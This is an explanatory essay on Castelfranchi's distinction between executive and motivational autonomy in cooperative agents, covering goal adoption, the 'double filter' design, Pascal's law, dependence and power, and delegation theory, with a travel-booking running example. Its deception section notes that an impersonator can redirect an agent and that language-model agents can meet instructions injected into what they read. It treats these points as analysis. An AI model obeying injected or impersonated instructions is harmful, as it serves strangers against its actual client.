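# Executive and Motivational Autonomy in Cooperative Agents

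## What executive and motivational autonomy are

Executive autonomy and motivational autonomy are two kinds of independence an agent can have when it works for or with others. An agent has executive autonomy when it chooses the means to a goal, whoever set the goal. It has motivational autonomy, or goal autonomy, when it controls which goals it pursues, including whether it adopts someone else's goal. A car's navigation system picks the route but not the destination, so it has a little executive autonomy and no motivational autonomy.

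Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist at Italy's National Research Council, introduced the distinction in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995). He was writing for researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which computer programs cooperate, compete or bargain with one another and with people. Such programs have to influence each other to work together, and Castelfranchi wanted to know which features of an agent's design keep it in control of its own beliefs and goals under that influence. One feature he proposed was a "double filter" that outside influence has to pass through before it changes what the agent believes or wants.

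### Agents, goals, means and plans

In this literature, an agent is a system whose own goals regulate what it does. Castelfranchi's lecture *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011) excludes things like rain and cold, which are "agents" only in the sense that they cause effects. It also excludes systems that merely respond to a stimulus, because nothing inside them represents what their behaviour is useful for, even though it may be useful. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (2022), he calls a purpose that isn't represented in the system a "function" and keeps "goal" for a representation that steers behaviour.

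The steering works as it does in a thermostat. The agent compares its representation of some state of the world with how things are, and acts only when the two differ. Castelfranchi treats desires as a special kind of goal, pleasant and arising from within, and says that goals can also come from promises, duties, norms and other people's requests. An agent does not have to pursue every goal it has. It can hope for good weather, or leave the work to somebody else.

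Means are whatever brings about a goal. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), from the National Research Council institute where Castelfranchi worked, describes an agent by its beliefs, its goals, the elementary actions it can perform, its resources, and a library of plans, which are rules for combining actions. An intention has two layers, a goal and an action to achieve it. Someone who intends *that* she be in Turin on Friday also intends *to do* something to get there, such as catching the eight o'clock train. Executive autonomy is an agent's freedom to choose its actions, and motivational autonomy is its freedom to choose the goals those actions serve.

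### Autonomous from whom, and in what

Castelfranchi's central claim is that autonomy is a relation, so "this agent is autonomous" is incomplete. A complete statement has the form "X is autonomous from Y, in context C, with respect to goal G." Changing any one of these terms can change whether the statement is true. A travel assistant may ignore instructions from its client's colleagues but obey the client. It may choose hotels freely for domestic trips but need approval for foreign ones, or be free to choose hotels but not flights.

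An agent can be autonomous from its physical environment or from another agent. It is autonomous from its environment when its response to a stimulus depends on how it interprets the stimulus in light of its goals, not on the stimulus alone. Castelfranchi calls independence from another agent social autonomy. In *Autonomy for AGI* (2012), a commentary on a review of cognitive architectures, he complained that the review did not analyse the notion of autonomy. He pointed out that an agent might be autonomous in its planning and still lack permission to act on its plans.

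The same commentary contains his clearest statement of the difference between the two forms. A system with goal autonomy follows its own internal motives, while a system without it executes outside orders and can choose at most when and how to carry them out. In the 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi described having one's own goals as the complete form of autonomy and executive autonomy as a lesser form.

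The terms are not used consistently, even by their inventors. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Rino Falcone and Castelfranchi used "executive autonomy" for an agent that may decide only how to carry out a plan the client has fully specified, and "planning autonomy" for an agent that may choose its own plan. In the broader sense, which fits the contrast with motivational autonomy better, executive autonomy also includes choosing the plan.

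Recent writing on AI agents tends to use "autonomy" in something near the executive sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. Operating without user involvement often goes together with choosing one's means, but they are separate properties. One of the paper's examples is an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background of an application all day. This agent is highly autonomous by the paper's definition, but in Castelfranchi's terms it has no motivational autonomy and very little executive autonomy, since it has only one tool to choose from.

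### One trip, four arrangements

Suppose a client asks an agent to arrange a two-day trip to Turin for at most 400 euros. The goal is a state of affairs in which the client has transport and a bed for the two days and has spent no more than 400 euros. The means are the trains, the hotel and the order in which the agent books them. The agent may or may not be free to choose the route, or to decide whether to take the job.

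A freelance travel planner has both motivational and executive autonomy. She can turn the client away because she is busy or because the fee is too low. If she accepts, she can pick a slow train to afford a hotel near the station. A software assistant built to adopt every request from its owner as a goal has only executive autonomy. It compares the same trains and hotels, perhaps more thoroughly than the planner, but it cannot turn the job down.

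In the reverse, less familiar case, an agent has motivational autonomy but almost no executive autonomy. For example, a freelance booking clerk who is given the train numbers, hotel and room type can refuse the work, but if he accepts it, he only has to buy what is listed. A booking script that runs through the same list whenever the client presses a button has neither kind of autonomy.

The assistant and the freelancer differ in how a request becomes a goal, which is a separate part of the design from route planning. Better planning would not make the assistant more like the freelancer. Even if it could search every timetable in Europe, it still could not decide whether to arrange the trip.

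An agent that chooses the means to an end also creates new goals. An assistant that settles on the 8:10 train acquires the goal of getting the client to the station by eight, which nobody gave it. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply-chain systems, treats the origin of goals and tasks as a central dimension of autonomy, and counts the ability to generate intermediate goals and turn them into tasks as a mark of growing autonomy. The assistant scores well by that measure, but all the goals it generates serve an end it had no power to refuse, so they belong to its executive autonomy. The distinction between executive and motivational autonomy is sharp only when the client's goal is definite. If the client asks the assistant to "sort out my week", the assistant has to decide what a sorted-out week would be, so in choosing the means it also partly chooses the end.

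### Where goals come from

The 2011 lecture lists four origins for an agent's goals. Some goals are given, whether by evolution, by a designer who builds in a fixed set of motives, or by somebody who writes them in from outside. The agent learns others. It may pick up an instrumental goal by imitation or by accident, and it may come to value for its own sake something it first wanted as a means. For example, a planner who has hunted for low fares for years may keep doing so when money no longer matters. The agent derives a third group by reasoning, as the assistant derived the goal of reaching the station. It adopts the last group from other agents, through free help, exchange, cooperation, norms and orders.

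Castelfranchi separates orders from goals that someone writes into an agent from outside, although in both cases another party decides what the agent is to do. He does so because an agent can choose to disobey an order, and so needs some motive of its own for complying. The agent has no real choice about a goal that someone writes in, and he denies that it adopts such a goal at all.

### The definition of goal adoption

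The lecture gives adoption a formal definition:

(Goal-adopt x y p) = (R-Goal x p (BEL x (Goal y p)))

Here x is the agent that adopts the goal, y is the agent whose goal it is, and p is a state of affairs, in the example that the client has a two-day trip to Turin within 400 euros. (Goal y p) means that y has the goal that p, and (BEL x (Goal y p)) means that x believes that y has this goal. R-Goal stands for a relativised goal, which an agent holds on a condition. It takes an agent, a state of affairs and the condition, which in this definition is x's belief about y. The whole formula means that x adopts the goal that p from y when x has the goal that p because, and for as long as, x believes that y has it.

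This rules out coincidence. Two travellers who both want the last seat on a train have similar goals, but neither has the goal because the other does, so neither has adopted the other's goal. The definition also doesn't require a request, since x needs a belief about what y wants and can either infer it or be told. A colleague who notices the Turin meeting in the client's calendar and books a room unasked has adopted the goal as fully as the planner who received an email.

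The most important consequence for delegation is that the agent should drop an adopted goal when it stops believing that the client has that goal. Suppose the organisers call off the meeting and the client tells the agent that she no longer wants to travel. The agent should then drop the goal of arranging the trip and everything it derived from that goal, such as holding a seat or finding a hotel, because on Castelfranchi's account the value of a means comes from the value of its end. If the agent carries on booking, either it had some further reason to want the trip, such as a commission, or it never held the goal as an adopted one. In the second case, its designers may have stored "arrange the trip" as a free-standing instruction with no link to what anybody wants. Such an agent does not stop when the client changes her mind, unless somebody separately switches it off.

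Castelfranchi's informal wording differs slightly from his formula. In the informal wording, x takes on the goal "since and until it is the goal of Y", so the adopted goal depends on what y actually wants, whereas in the formula it depends on what x believes y wants. If the client changes her mind and tells no one, then by the formula the agent still has the goal and keeps pursuing it until it learns of the change. An agent that adopts goals therefore has to keep its beliefs about the client up to date. It is also open to deception, since anyone who can convince it that the client now wants to go to Milan can redirect its work without changing its goals directly.

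### Reasons for adopting a goal

The formula has no term for why x cares what y wants. Castelfranchi includes this reason in a diagram of four goals, one above another. The lowest is the intention to perform some action. The second is the adopted goal, that p, and the third is the goal that y should obtain p. The highest is x's motive, which may be selfish or concerned with others, and the lecture describes three kinds of motive.

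Goal adoption is altruistic, or terminal, when the adopter seeks no further advantage from it. For example, someone might plan a friend's trip simply so that the friend can go. Castelfranchi thinks this is possible but rare.

Much more often, adoption is instrumental. The planner arranges the trip for the fee, just as the butcher and the baker in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* supply dinner out of regard for their own interest. She has to understand what the client wants and aim at it, though she may not care about it for its own sake. Each side adopts the other's goal on condition that the other does the same, so each has an incentive to take the benefit without doing its part.

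Cooperative adoption rests on a common goal. For example, two colleagues have to present a joint project in Turin and neither can do it alone, so one books the trip while the other prepares the slides. Castelfranchi allows that this could count as a sub-case of instrumental adoption, since each colleague gains by it. He treats it separately because the incentives differ. A colleague who lets her partner down also defeats her own goal.

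In all three cases the adopter keeps its motivational autonomy. It adopts the other agent's goal only because the goal serves something it already wants, and it could have refused on the same grounds. The 1995 paper lists "self-interested goal adoption" among the properties that guarantee an agent's control over its goals. This can include altruism. Castelfranchi insists in the lecture that self-motivated does not mean selfish, and concern for a friend can itself be the top-level motive. When a designer writes a goal in directly, the goal serves no higher motive, so the agent has nothing to weigh it against and no reason of its own to accept or refuse it.

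Coercion is a difficult case for this account. An employee who arranges the trip because her manager would otherwise dismiss her has a motive, and by the lecture's classification she has adopted the goal. She formally keeps her motivational autonomy, but it is worth rather little. Castelfranchi could reply that motivational autonomy depends on whether a decision goes through the agent's own goals, not on how good her options are. The threat works through the employee's own goals, so she could still refuse and accept the consequences, which the software assistant could not do. Power would then be a separate limit, and the 1995 paper ends by arguing that power relations and dependence should restrict an agent's autonomy.

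A different objection is that an artificial agent's highest-level motives also come from outside, because somebody designed or trained them. If that disqualifies them, no machine has motivational autonomy, and it is unclear why human beings, whose basic motives come from evolution, should have it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes dropping the question of origin. On its theory, an agent's goals may come from construction, training or transfer, and the agent is autonomous if no one retains authority over how it pursues them. An agent whose owner can revoke or override its goals is a delegated agent, however well it can run itself.

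The relational view considerably weakens this objection. An agent can owe its basic motives to its designer and still be autonomous from a later client, if it adopts the client's requests only when they serve those motives. Retained authority captures something that the origin of goals misses, but it combines the power to withdraw a task with the power to force one on an agent that has declined it. Only the power to force a task takes away the agent's motivational autonomy. Withdrawal leaves it intact because an adopted goal lapses anyway when the client gives it up.

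### Dependence

Falcone and Castelfranchi list self-sufficiency as a separate meaning of autonomy, in which an agent is more autonomous the less it needs others for a task. An agent can have motivational autonomy without being self-sufficient. One agent depends on another when it has a goal that it cannot reach alone and that the other can bring about. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence* calls this objective dependence, because it holds whether or not either agent knows about it. Agents can depend on resources in the same way.

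The freelance planner cannot get her client to Turin on her own. She depends on the train company, the hotel and the booking site that connects her to both, but none of them decided that she should take the job. The definition of dependence makes this almost trivial, since an agent can depend on someone only for a goal it already has. A hermit who wants nothing beyond his garden depends on hardly anyone, while an ambitious person may depend on hundreds of people even if she chooses all her goals herself.

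Dependence can nonetheless weaken motivational autonomy. If only one booking site sells train tickets to Turin, it can require the planner to recommend its partner hotels in exchange for access, and she may well adopt that goal. If five sites sell them, she can go elsewhere. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence* distinguishes an agent that needs any one of several others, and so has alternatives, from one that needs all of them and is vulnerable to each. A planner who wrongly believes there is only one site is as likely to give in as one who really has no alternative.

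The other party can also deliberately exploit such beliefs. In this theory, influence means changing another agent's beliefs or goals to change what it does. According to *Bounded autonomy*, a summary of Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi's book *Cognitive and Social Action* (1995), one agent can get another to adopt a goal that is not in the other's interest. The summary reports the book's conclusion that dependence and influence together limit the autonomy of every social agent. Castelfranchi and Falcone, in *Founding Autonomy* (2004), argued that joining a group or organisation restricts an agent but may also provide powers and resources that increase its autonomy. For example, a planner who joins an agency has to follow its rules but gains access to fares she could not get alone.

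Researchers have not settled on one of these notions. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) found two rival views in the field: that an autonomous agent generates its own goals from its own motivations, and that relations of dependence determine the degree of autonomy. It placed Castelfranchi and Falcone with the second view, which fits much of their work, though the 2011 lecture also emphasizes having one's own goals and so draws on both. Experimenters have begun to vary the components of autonomy directly. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) manipulated an AI system's freedom from outside control and its capacity to generate its own goals and means.

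### The client's question

A client, the person or agent that hands over a task, usually wants the contractor that receives it to be free to choose its means. Falcone and Castelfranchi gave the main reason, which is that the client often lacks the local and current knowledge a good plan needs and so has to leave part of the task open. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) likewise holds that delegation succeeds only if the contractor has enough discretion and its goals match the client's. But a contractor with this freedom is slower to obey and more likely to produce something the client did not expect. How free the contractor should be in its goals is a harder decision, and people seem to treat it as a separate one. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged how much work an AI should execute separately from where authority over consequential decisions should remain. A contractor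 with no motivational autonomy will never refuse its client, but it may be just as unable to refuse a stranger whose request arrives through the same channel. A contractor with a great deal of motivational autonomy can refuse either. Because autonomy is a relation, a client can in principle ask for a contractor that is autonomous from everyone but her, provided that the contractor can reliably tell whose goal it is being offered.

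## The double filter: a 1995 design for agents that resist influence

A contractor that works only for its client has to check each request before acting on it. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi proposed building such checks into the agent's architecture, the fixed arrangement of parts that turns incoming information into beliefs, goals and actions. His double filter has one filter on beliefs and another on goals. A message from another agent changes what the agent does only if the agent comes to believe something because of it and then finds a reason among its own goals to act on that belief.

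In the paper's abstract, Castelfranchi writes that relevance, credibility and "introspective competence" guarantee the agent's control over its beliefs, while self-interested adoption and indirect influencing guarantee its control over its goals. He does not explain there how an agent applies these tests or in what order, so any step-by-step account is an interpretation. His later writings support some parts of such an account and leave others open.

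He began with the physical environment. If outside events cause an agent's behaviour, it is unclear in what sense the agent controls it, a difficulty he called the "Descartes problem". His solution was "cognitive reactivity", in which an agent can react to events through its beliefs and goals. For example, an office worker who hears a fire alarm leaves the building because she believes there is a fire and wants to be safe. If she knows it is a drill, she may finish her email first. A request is also an outside event, but somebody makes it to produce a certain reaction, so an agent needs more protection against requests than against alarms.

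### Agents that help automatically

Castelfranchi also criticised "current postulates" about rational interacting agents, arguing that they could limit the agents' autonomy. Postulates here are assumptions about every agent in a formal model. The abstract doesn't list the ones he meant, but other work of the period suggests two likely candidates.

One is automatic benevolence. As d'Inverno and Luck (1996) described it, this is the assumption that agents will cooperate with one another whenever and wherever they can. An agent in such a model only has to announce its goal and the others start planning with it, so negotiation shrinks to deciding who takes which part of the work. The two computer scientists concluded that benevolence of this kind has no place in models of autonomous agents. In the notation of Castelfranchi's definition of goal adoption, the postulate would read:

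(BEL x (Goal y p)) → (Goal x p)

That is, whenever x believes that y has the goal that p, x has that goal too. Under this formula, x does not decide whether to take on the goal. Suppose a software assistant works this way. Its client wants to be in Turin on Friday, but her colleague wants her in Milan. The assistant acquires both goals and has no goal of its own that would favour either.

The assistant's designers could add a compatibility check, so that it accepts only requests that fit the goals it already has. When two requests conflict, it then accepts the one that arrives first. If the colleague writes at nine and the client at ten, the assistant turns down its own client because the slot is full, without comparing the value of the two trips. In both versions, the assistant has no motivational autonomy from anyone who can send it a message it understands, because its goals depend entirely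 on what other agents ask for and when they ask.

The other likely target is a group of assumptions about what agents know. In *Emergent Functionality Among Intelligent Systems*, Castelfranchi and Conte (1992) rejected a "hypercognitive" view of agents that they found mainly in logic-based models. In this view, agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs (omniscience), know all their own beliefs and wants (introspection), and have mutual knowledge of one another's beliefs and wants (mental transparence). They objected that such models miss cooperation that no participant has in mind. For instance, producers who only want to sell and consumers who only want useful goods together raise the quality of what is on the market without planning to.

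These assumptions would also weaken the control over beliefs that the double filter is meant to provide, though this point goes beyond the 1992 argument. Anyone who got an omniscient agent to accept a premise would get it to accept all the consequences at once, without further checks. Mental transparence would make deception impossible, but it would also show everyone which of an agent's goals to appeal to. Adding automatic benevolence would make every agent adopt the goals of all the others.

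### A request passes through the filters

Suppose a client emails a freelance travel planner to request a hotel room in Turin for Thursday and Friday nights, and offers 60 euros for the booking. The email also contains a paragraph on the history of Turin's trams, a warning that the hotels are nearly full, and a remark that the planner always enjoys Turin jobs.

Relevance determines which parts of the email the planner considers. Castelfranchi's 2011 lecture *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* treats relevance as the usefulness of information for an agent's goals. Information is worth more when the goal it serves is more important and when the agent needs it more to reach that goal. The planner reads about the room and the fee but skips the part about the trams, which she would have read if she were planning a city tour. Her goals therefore already influence the filter on beliefs.

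The planner believes only the remaining claims that she finds credible. She checks that the email came from the client's usual address, recalls that the client has paid before, and finds plenty of hotel rooms on a booking site. So she believes that the client wants a room and will pay, but not that the hotels are nearly full. Castelfranchi later called this ability "autonomy in believing" in his commentary in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012), edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin. An agent with this autonomy forms its beliefs from arguments, evidence and independent sources, so it can resist false information and choose its goals based on its own beliefs. If the client had been the planner's only source about hotels in Turin, she could hardly have doubted the warning.

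*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) proposes a similar test for groups of language-model agents. Agents in discussion may treat confidence, prestige or the size of a majority as evidence, and so converge on a false conclusion with great certainty. Under Alqithami's protocol, the agents may communicate freely, but a public contract limits which changes of belief are admissible. Unlike Castelfranchi's filter, which is part of each agent, this one is part of the group's shared rules, which makes it easier for outsiders to inspect. It also makes an individual agent's control over its beliefs depend on whoever wrote the contract.

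The client's remark that the planner always enjoys Turin jobs is a claim about the planner's mind, and "introspective competence" most plausibly concerns such claims. The planner knows better than the client what she enjoys, and she remembers that the last Turin job was miserable. Castelfranchi may instead have meant an agent's general ability to inspect its beliefs, which it needs to compare a new claim with what it already believes. The two readings are compatible, and on either one the test protects the planner against people who try to influence her by telling her what she wants.

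The planner now believes that the client wants a room, that she will pay 60 euros, and that rooms are available. Under automatic benevolence she would already have the goal of getting the client a room. In Castelfranchi's design she does not have it yet, because she must first find a goal of her own that the booking would serve.

She wants to earn money, and the booking would help. According to the lecture, goals can conflict either because they contradict each other logically or because they compete for a resource such as time, effort or money. The booking will take an hour that she had set aside for another client, so she has to compare the two. She may find that 60 euros is not enough but that the prospect of a regular customer persuades her to accept. The lecture includes such an added prospect among an agent's motivating goals if the agent would not have made the choice without it, even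 though it did not prompt the agent to start deliberating.

If the planner accepts, she adopts the client's goal and can then form an intention, which again depends on what she believes. *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics*, by Castelfranchi and Paglieri, analyses how beliefs lead an agent from a desire to an intention. The lecture mentions some of the beliefs required, such as that the goal is achievable and that achieving it depends on the agent. If the planner had found every hotel in Turin full, she might have been willing to help but still formed no intention to book.

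### Promises, threats and Pascal's law

Suppose the client also wants the planner to believe that a certain hotel is quiet, and offers her 100 euros to believe it. The planner might take the money, but neither the offer nor a threat would give her a reason to think the hotel is quiet. Castelfranchi calls this the "non negotiability of beliefs", or Pascal's law, which holds that nobody can change another agent's beliefs by promises or threats.

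The name of Pascal's law presumably refers to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Pascal saw that a person may accept this argument and still be unable to believe. He advised such a person to act like a believer, taking holy water and having masses said, and expected belief to follow. The client can use the same indirect method by paying the planner to spend a week reading only the hotel's favourable reviews, after which the planner may well think the hotel quiet. Pascal's law rules out buying the belief itself, but not paying for the attention that leads to it. Varied sources protect an agent against this method.

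Promises and threats do change some beliefs. When the client offers the planner 60 euros for the booking, the planner finds the client credible and so believes that the client will pay. In a 2007 article, Castelfranchi and Marco Guerini discussed why people find promises and threats credible, and argued that the deeper difference between the two is the choice each presents. A promise presents a choice between a gain and a missed gain, while a threat presents a choice between two losses. If the client threatens a bad review unless the planner works for nothing, the planner loses either an hour or some of her reputation. Under a promise or a threat, she first forms a belief about the consequences of her choice and then consults her own goals. The client can therefore pay the planner to make the booking, or even to say that the hotel is quiet, but payment cannot make the planner believe that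 it is.

This asymmetry gives the filter on goals much of its value. If money could change the planner's beliefs directly, anyone rich enough could pay her to believe that a job served her interests, and she would then accept the job by her own standards. An agent's goals may affect which information it considers, since relevance depends on them, but under Pascal's law they do not affect what it takes to be true.

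Castelfranchi presents the law as a fact about agents, but it is at best approximately true of humans, who sometimes believe what they would like to be true. For artificial agents, it is better understood as a design requirement, because a programmer could easily write an agent that stores as true any sentence it is rewarded for storing. Such an agent would have no reliable control over its beliefs or its goals.

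### Influence by way of beliefs

Indirect influencing, the other guarantee on goals, seems to mean that others cannot place a goal in the agent directly and can change what it wants only by changing what it believes. The 2011 lecture also treats influence as a question of where to act on another agent's mind, and illustrates this with a diagram that links beliefs to a goal, an intention and an action.

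A rival who wants to stop the planner from booking the room can target several of her beliefs, though she can check each claim he makes. He can tell her that the client has already found a room, which leaves her nothing to do, or that a trade fair has filled every hotel, which makes the goal seem unreachable. He can remove her motive by telling her that the client has stopped paying her bills. Or he can offer her a better-paid job for the same hour, so that booking the room conflicts with a stronger goal.

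The lecture leaves emotions and bodily needs out of this model of influence, although elsewhere it describes how they change the weight of a goal without any argument. A caller who makes the planner anxious may strengthen her wish to avoid trouble and get her to agree to a job without telling her anything new about it. Neither filter covers this kind of influence. A designer may be able to prevent it in an artificial agent by leaving out anything that works like an emotion. The thesis that influence passes through beliefs describes only part of how people are influenced.

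### Deception

Deception is a more serious difficulty, because a deceiver can satisfy both filters. Suppose a fraudster copies the client's address and style, asks for the same room and promises the same fee. The request is relevant and credible, makes no doubtful claim about the planner's mind, and appeals to her wish to earn money. She books the room, and the fraudster has used her for his own ends without changing her goals.

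Castelfranchi could reply that his design is meant to protect an agent's control over its decisions, not to make it infallible. People often make autonomous decisions based on false information. The planner can also recover from the mistake, because an adopted goal is dropped when the agent stops holding the belief behind it. Once she phones the client and learns the truth, she has no reason to continue.

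The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves the double filter vulnerable to deception, one of the most common kinds of influence that Castelfranchi meant it to defend against. With both filters in place, whose goals an agent serves depends largely on how well it checks what others tell it. A phone call before booking would have helped the planner, whereas a better filter on goals would not have. The same weakness matters for language-model agents, which can encounter instructions injected into the material they read.

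Some false beliefs are harder to correct than one about a sender's address. As *Bounded autonomy* notes, an agent can be wrong about its own interests or unaware of some of them, and its immediate interests can conflict with its long-term ones. A flatterer might persuade the planner that an exclusive contract is good for her career when it will leave her with a single customer. Introspective competence is little help here, because being the best authority on what she wants doesn't tell the planner what will be good for her in five years.

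### Altruism

Self-interested adoption seems to exclude altruism, which is a possible motive in the 2011 lecture. If an agent adopts another's goal only when doing so serves one of its own, it is hard to see how it could help someone simply for that person's sake.

One response is to accept the conclusion that autonomous agents are selfish, as d'Inverno and Luck do. In their view, an agent adopts even a goal that people would usually call altruistic to satisfy a selfish motivation. This makes the theory uniform, but the word "selfish" then covers everything an agent could do. It would no longer distinguish a planner who books a friend's trip for free from one who overcharges a stranger.

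A better reply is Castelfranchi's distinction between being self-motivated and being selfish. The filter on goals requires only that the motive be the agent's own, and concern for a friend can meet this requirement, so "self-interested" is a misleading name for it. The concern itself cannot have come through the filter, because it would then have needed a further motive, and so on without end. It must therefore be inborn or learned.

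However, the reply raises a problem about automatic benevolence. A designer could give an agent one basic motive, to do whatever anyone asks, and then every request would serve one of the agent's own goals. The agent would formally have a filter, but it would never reject anything, so the agent would behave exactly like the automatic helper. The architecture alone therefore cannot guarantee motivational autonomy. The agent also needs motives that give it reason to refuse some requests.

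An altruist can have grounds for refusing a request. The planner may decline to book her friend's trip because the friend is ill and ought to stay at home, or because another friend needs her more. In a later lecture, Castelfranchi described social agents as "critically adopting our goals" rather than merely executing them. Such an agent has to compare the request with what it believes is good for the other person. It may judge wrongly, and its client then has to deal with a well-meaning refusal that an automatic helper would never have given.

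### Dependence and power

The 1995 paper's closing argument is that dependence and power relations should limit an agent's autonomy. This may be advice to modelers, who would otherwise describe agents as freer than they are, or a claim about what is good for a society of agents. The theory provides some support for both readings.

Dependence gives agents with this architecture a reason to cooperate. The planner depends on her clients for her income, so their requests interest her. If she inherited a fortune, most of their requests would stop passing her filter on goals. A society whose members needed nothing from one another would have little exchange, and any help they gave would have to come from altruism.

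It also gives some of them power, because in the lecture's networks an agent has power over any agent that depends on it for a goal. The dependence can be indirect. If the planner needs a booking site to reserve rooms, and the site needs a payment company to process its transactions, the planner depends on the payment company for her bookings, perhaps without knowing it exists. Agents that become aware of such relations form new goals in response, such as pleasing the company or finding a way around it.

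Castelfranchi made these relations more central to his theory in later years, and titled a 2000 paper *Founding Agent's "Autonomy" on Dependence Theory*. By 2004, Castelfranchi and Falcone were defining autonomy and dependence in terms of each other, so that an agent that is not autonomous from others with respect to a resource and a goal is dependent on them. They traced autonomy to internal resources, which include the agent's architecture, skills and knowledge, and to external ones, which competition, access, norms and helpful relations with others can provide or limit. The double filter concerns only the internal sources of autonomy.

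Better filters therefore do not protect an agent against power the way they protect it against deception. When the only available booking site threatens to shut the planner out unless she recommends its partner hotels, the threat is relevant, credible and true, so she may give in even if her filters work perfectly. The lecture allows for goals that an agent will not trade for anything. If honest advice is such a goal for her, she can refuse the demand and keep control of what she recommends, but she loses the means to book the rooms.

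## Delegation theory: how much freedom a delegated task leaves

The double filter governs whether an agent takes on another agent's goal. After taking it on, the agent may still have a great deal to decide, or almost nothing. Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed a theory of this remaining freedom in papers published between 1998 and 2001. In *Towards a Theory of Delegation for Agent-based Systems* (1998), they pointed out that one common meaning of "agent" is something that carries out tasks on somebody's behalf. They concluded that an account of an agent's autonomy should start from the kinds and levels of delegation.

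In this theory, a client delegates by including another agent's action in her own plan. She delegates a task, a pair x = (α, g) in which α is an action and g is the result it should bring about. For example, α might be buying a ticket for the 8:10 train, and g might be that the client has a seat to Turin. She may leave either part unstated but always delegates both, because delegating an action means also delegating some result of it, and delegating a result means also delegating at least one action that produces it, even if she doesn't know which. Falcone and Castelfranchi write Delegates(A B x) when client A delegates task x to contractor B, and Adopts(B A x) when B adopts the task for A.

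### Delegating with and without an agreement

A client can delegate a task without the contractor's consent or knowledge. Suppose the client has never been to the building where her Turin meeting takes place, but a colleague on the same train has been there many times. She plans to follow him from the station and doesn't look up the route. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation. The client exploits something the colleague will do anyway, without asking or influencing him.

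Strict delegation is based on an agreement. The contractor knows that the client is relying on it and accepts the task, often after a negotiation. Most of the conditions then become mutual beliefs, meaning each side holds them and believes the other does too.

| Condition | Weak delegation | Strict delegation |
|---|---|---|
| The client wants the task achieved | Required | Required, mutually believed |
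| The client believes the contractor is able to achieve it | Required | Required, mutually believed |
| The client believes the contractor will achieve it in time | Required from the start | Mutually believed after the agreement |
| The client prefers to achieve it through the contractor | Required | Required, mutually believed |
| The client has the goal that the contractor do it, and the goal of not doing it herself | Required | Mutually believed after the agreement |
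| The contractor believes it is able to achieve the task | Not required | Required, mutually believed |
| The contractor believes the client wants the task achieved | Not required | Mutually believed after the agreement |
| The contractor is committed to the client and intends to achieve the task for her | Not required | Mutually believed after the agreement |

A client who follows her colleague to a meeting must already believe that he will walk there, because she has nothing else to rely on. If she hires a planner instead, she can make the request without knowing whether the planner will agree, and the agreement then gives her reason to expect the work to be done.

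In weak delegation, the colleague keeps both forms of autonomy. He chose his destination for his own reasons and may take any route he likes. He has promised the client nothing, so she has no claim on him if he stops for coffee and she arrives late. Weak delegation also works with things that have no goals, such as a river that carries a raft downstream. Strict delegation gives the client a commitment, but she must first get the contractor to adopt her task.

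### How fully the client specifies the task

In closed delegation, the client believes she has specified the task completely and expects the contractor only to execute one or more elementary actions. For example, she gives a booking clerk the train numbers, the hotel and the room type. In open delegation, she names an abstract action or only a result, such as being in Turin on Friday, and leaves the contractor to find a plan. Many requests fall in between, such as "any train that arrives before noon", which sets a constraint but leaves several trains to choose from.

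A client and her assistant may disagree about how open a task is. If the client says "book the usual hotel", she may mean one particular hotel, while the assistant takes her to mean the usual price and area. She then believes she has delegated a closed task, and the assistant believes it has adopted an open one. Falcone and Castelfranchi expected such differences to cause misunderstandings and conflicts.

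A client can also let the contractor decide whether and when to act. With "Buy the return ticket if the fare drops below 60 euros", the client states the condition exactly and delegates only the job of watching the fare. If the instruction is "Buy the return ticket when it seems right", the contractor has to decide what the condition is. Even the first instruction can leave some discretion, since finding the lowest fare may require a plan.

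When a client delegates an open task, she also delegates work such as searching for a plan, comparing alternatives and choosing between them. Falcone and Castelfranchi call these meta-actions, and they call the contractor's share of the decisions its discretion. In their view, no delegation to an autonomous agent is completely closed, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions. For example, the booking clerk with the complete list still has to decide what to do if the payment page freezes.

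Openness also limits what the client knows, because she doesn't know which plan the assistant has chosen. The assistant, for its part, may not know what the trip is for, since she may delegate only the travel arrangements and keep the rest of her plan to herself. Neither then knows the whole plan they are carrying out together, although at least one agent knows each part. The 1998 paper treats the contractor's freedom to delegate further as another dimension of the theory. If the assistant delegates the hotel to a booking service, the whole plan becomes even harder for anyone to see.

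### Who checks the result

Plans usually include checks that their steps have worked. When a client delegates a step, she has to settle, explicitly or by default, who will check it. Falcone and Castelfranchi list at least four possibilities. She can leave the check to the contractor, as when the assistant confirms its own bookings. She can give it to a third agent, such as her secretary. She can keep it and read the confirmations herself. Or she can drop the check, and then nobody will know before Thursday whether the hotel has a room.

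In delegation theory, a contractor becomes more autonomous when the client either drops a check on the work or hands that check to the contractor. Handing it over protects the client more, because the contractor then has a duty to look for its own mistakes. Giving the check to a third party, such as a secretary, saves the client some time but leaves the contractor no freer.

Checking and specification can substitute for each other to some extent. A client who reads every itinerary before payment can leave the choice of train open, because she can still reject a bad one. If she sees the itinerary only after the assistant has bought a non-refundable ticket, she can notice a bad choice but can't undo it. A client who wants to leave the plan open therefore has to consider when the check happens as well as who does it.

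### Who decides when to act

Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish two kinds of initiative. A contractor acts *motu proprio*, or of its own accord, when it carries out a requested task at a time it chooses. For example, an assistant told on Monday to book the trip may wait until Wednesday because it expects fares to fall. A contractor gives proactive help when it acts without a request or goes beyond one, for example by offering to book the trip after seeing the meeting in the client's calendar.

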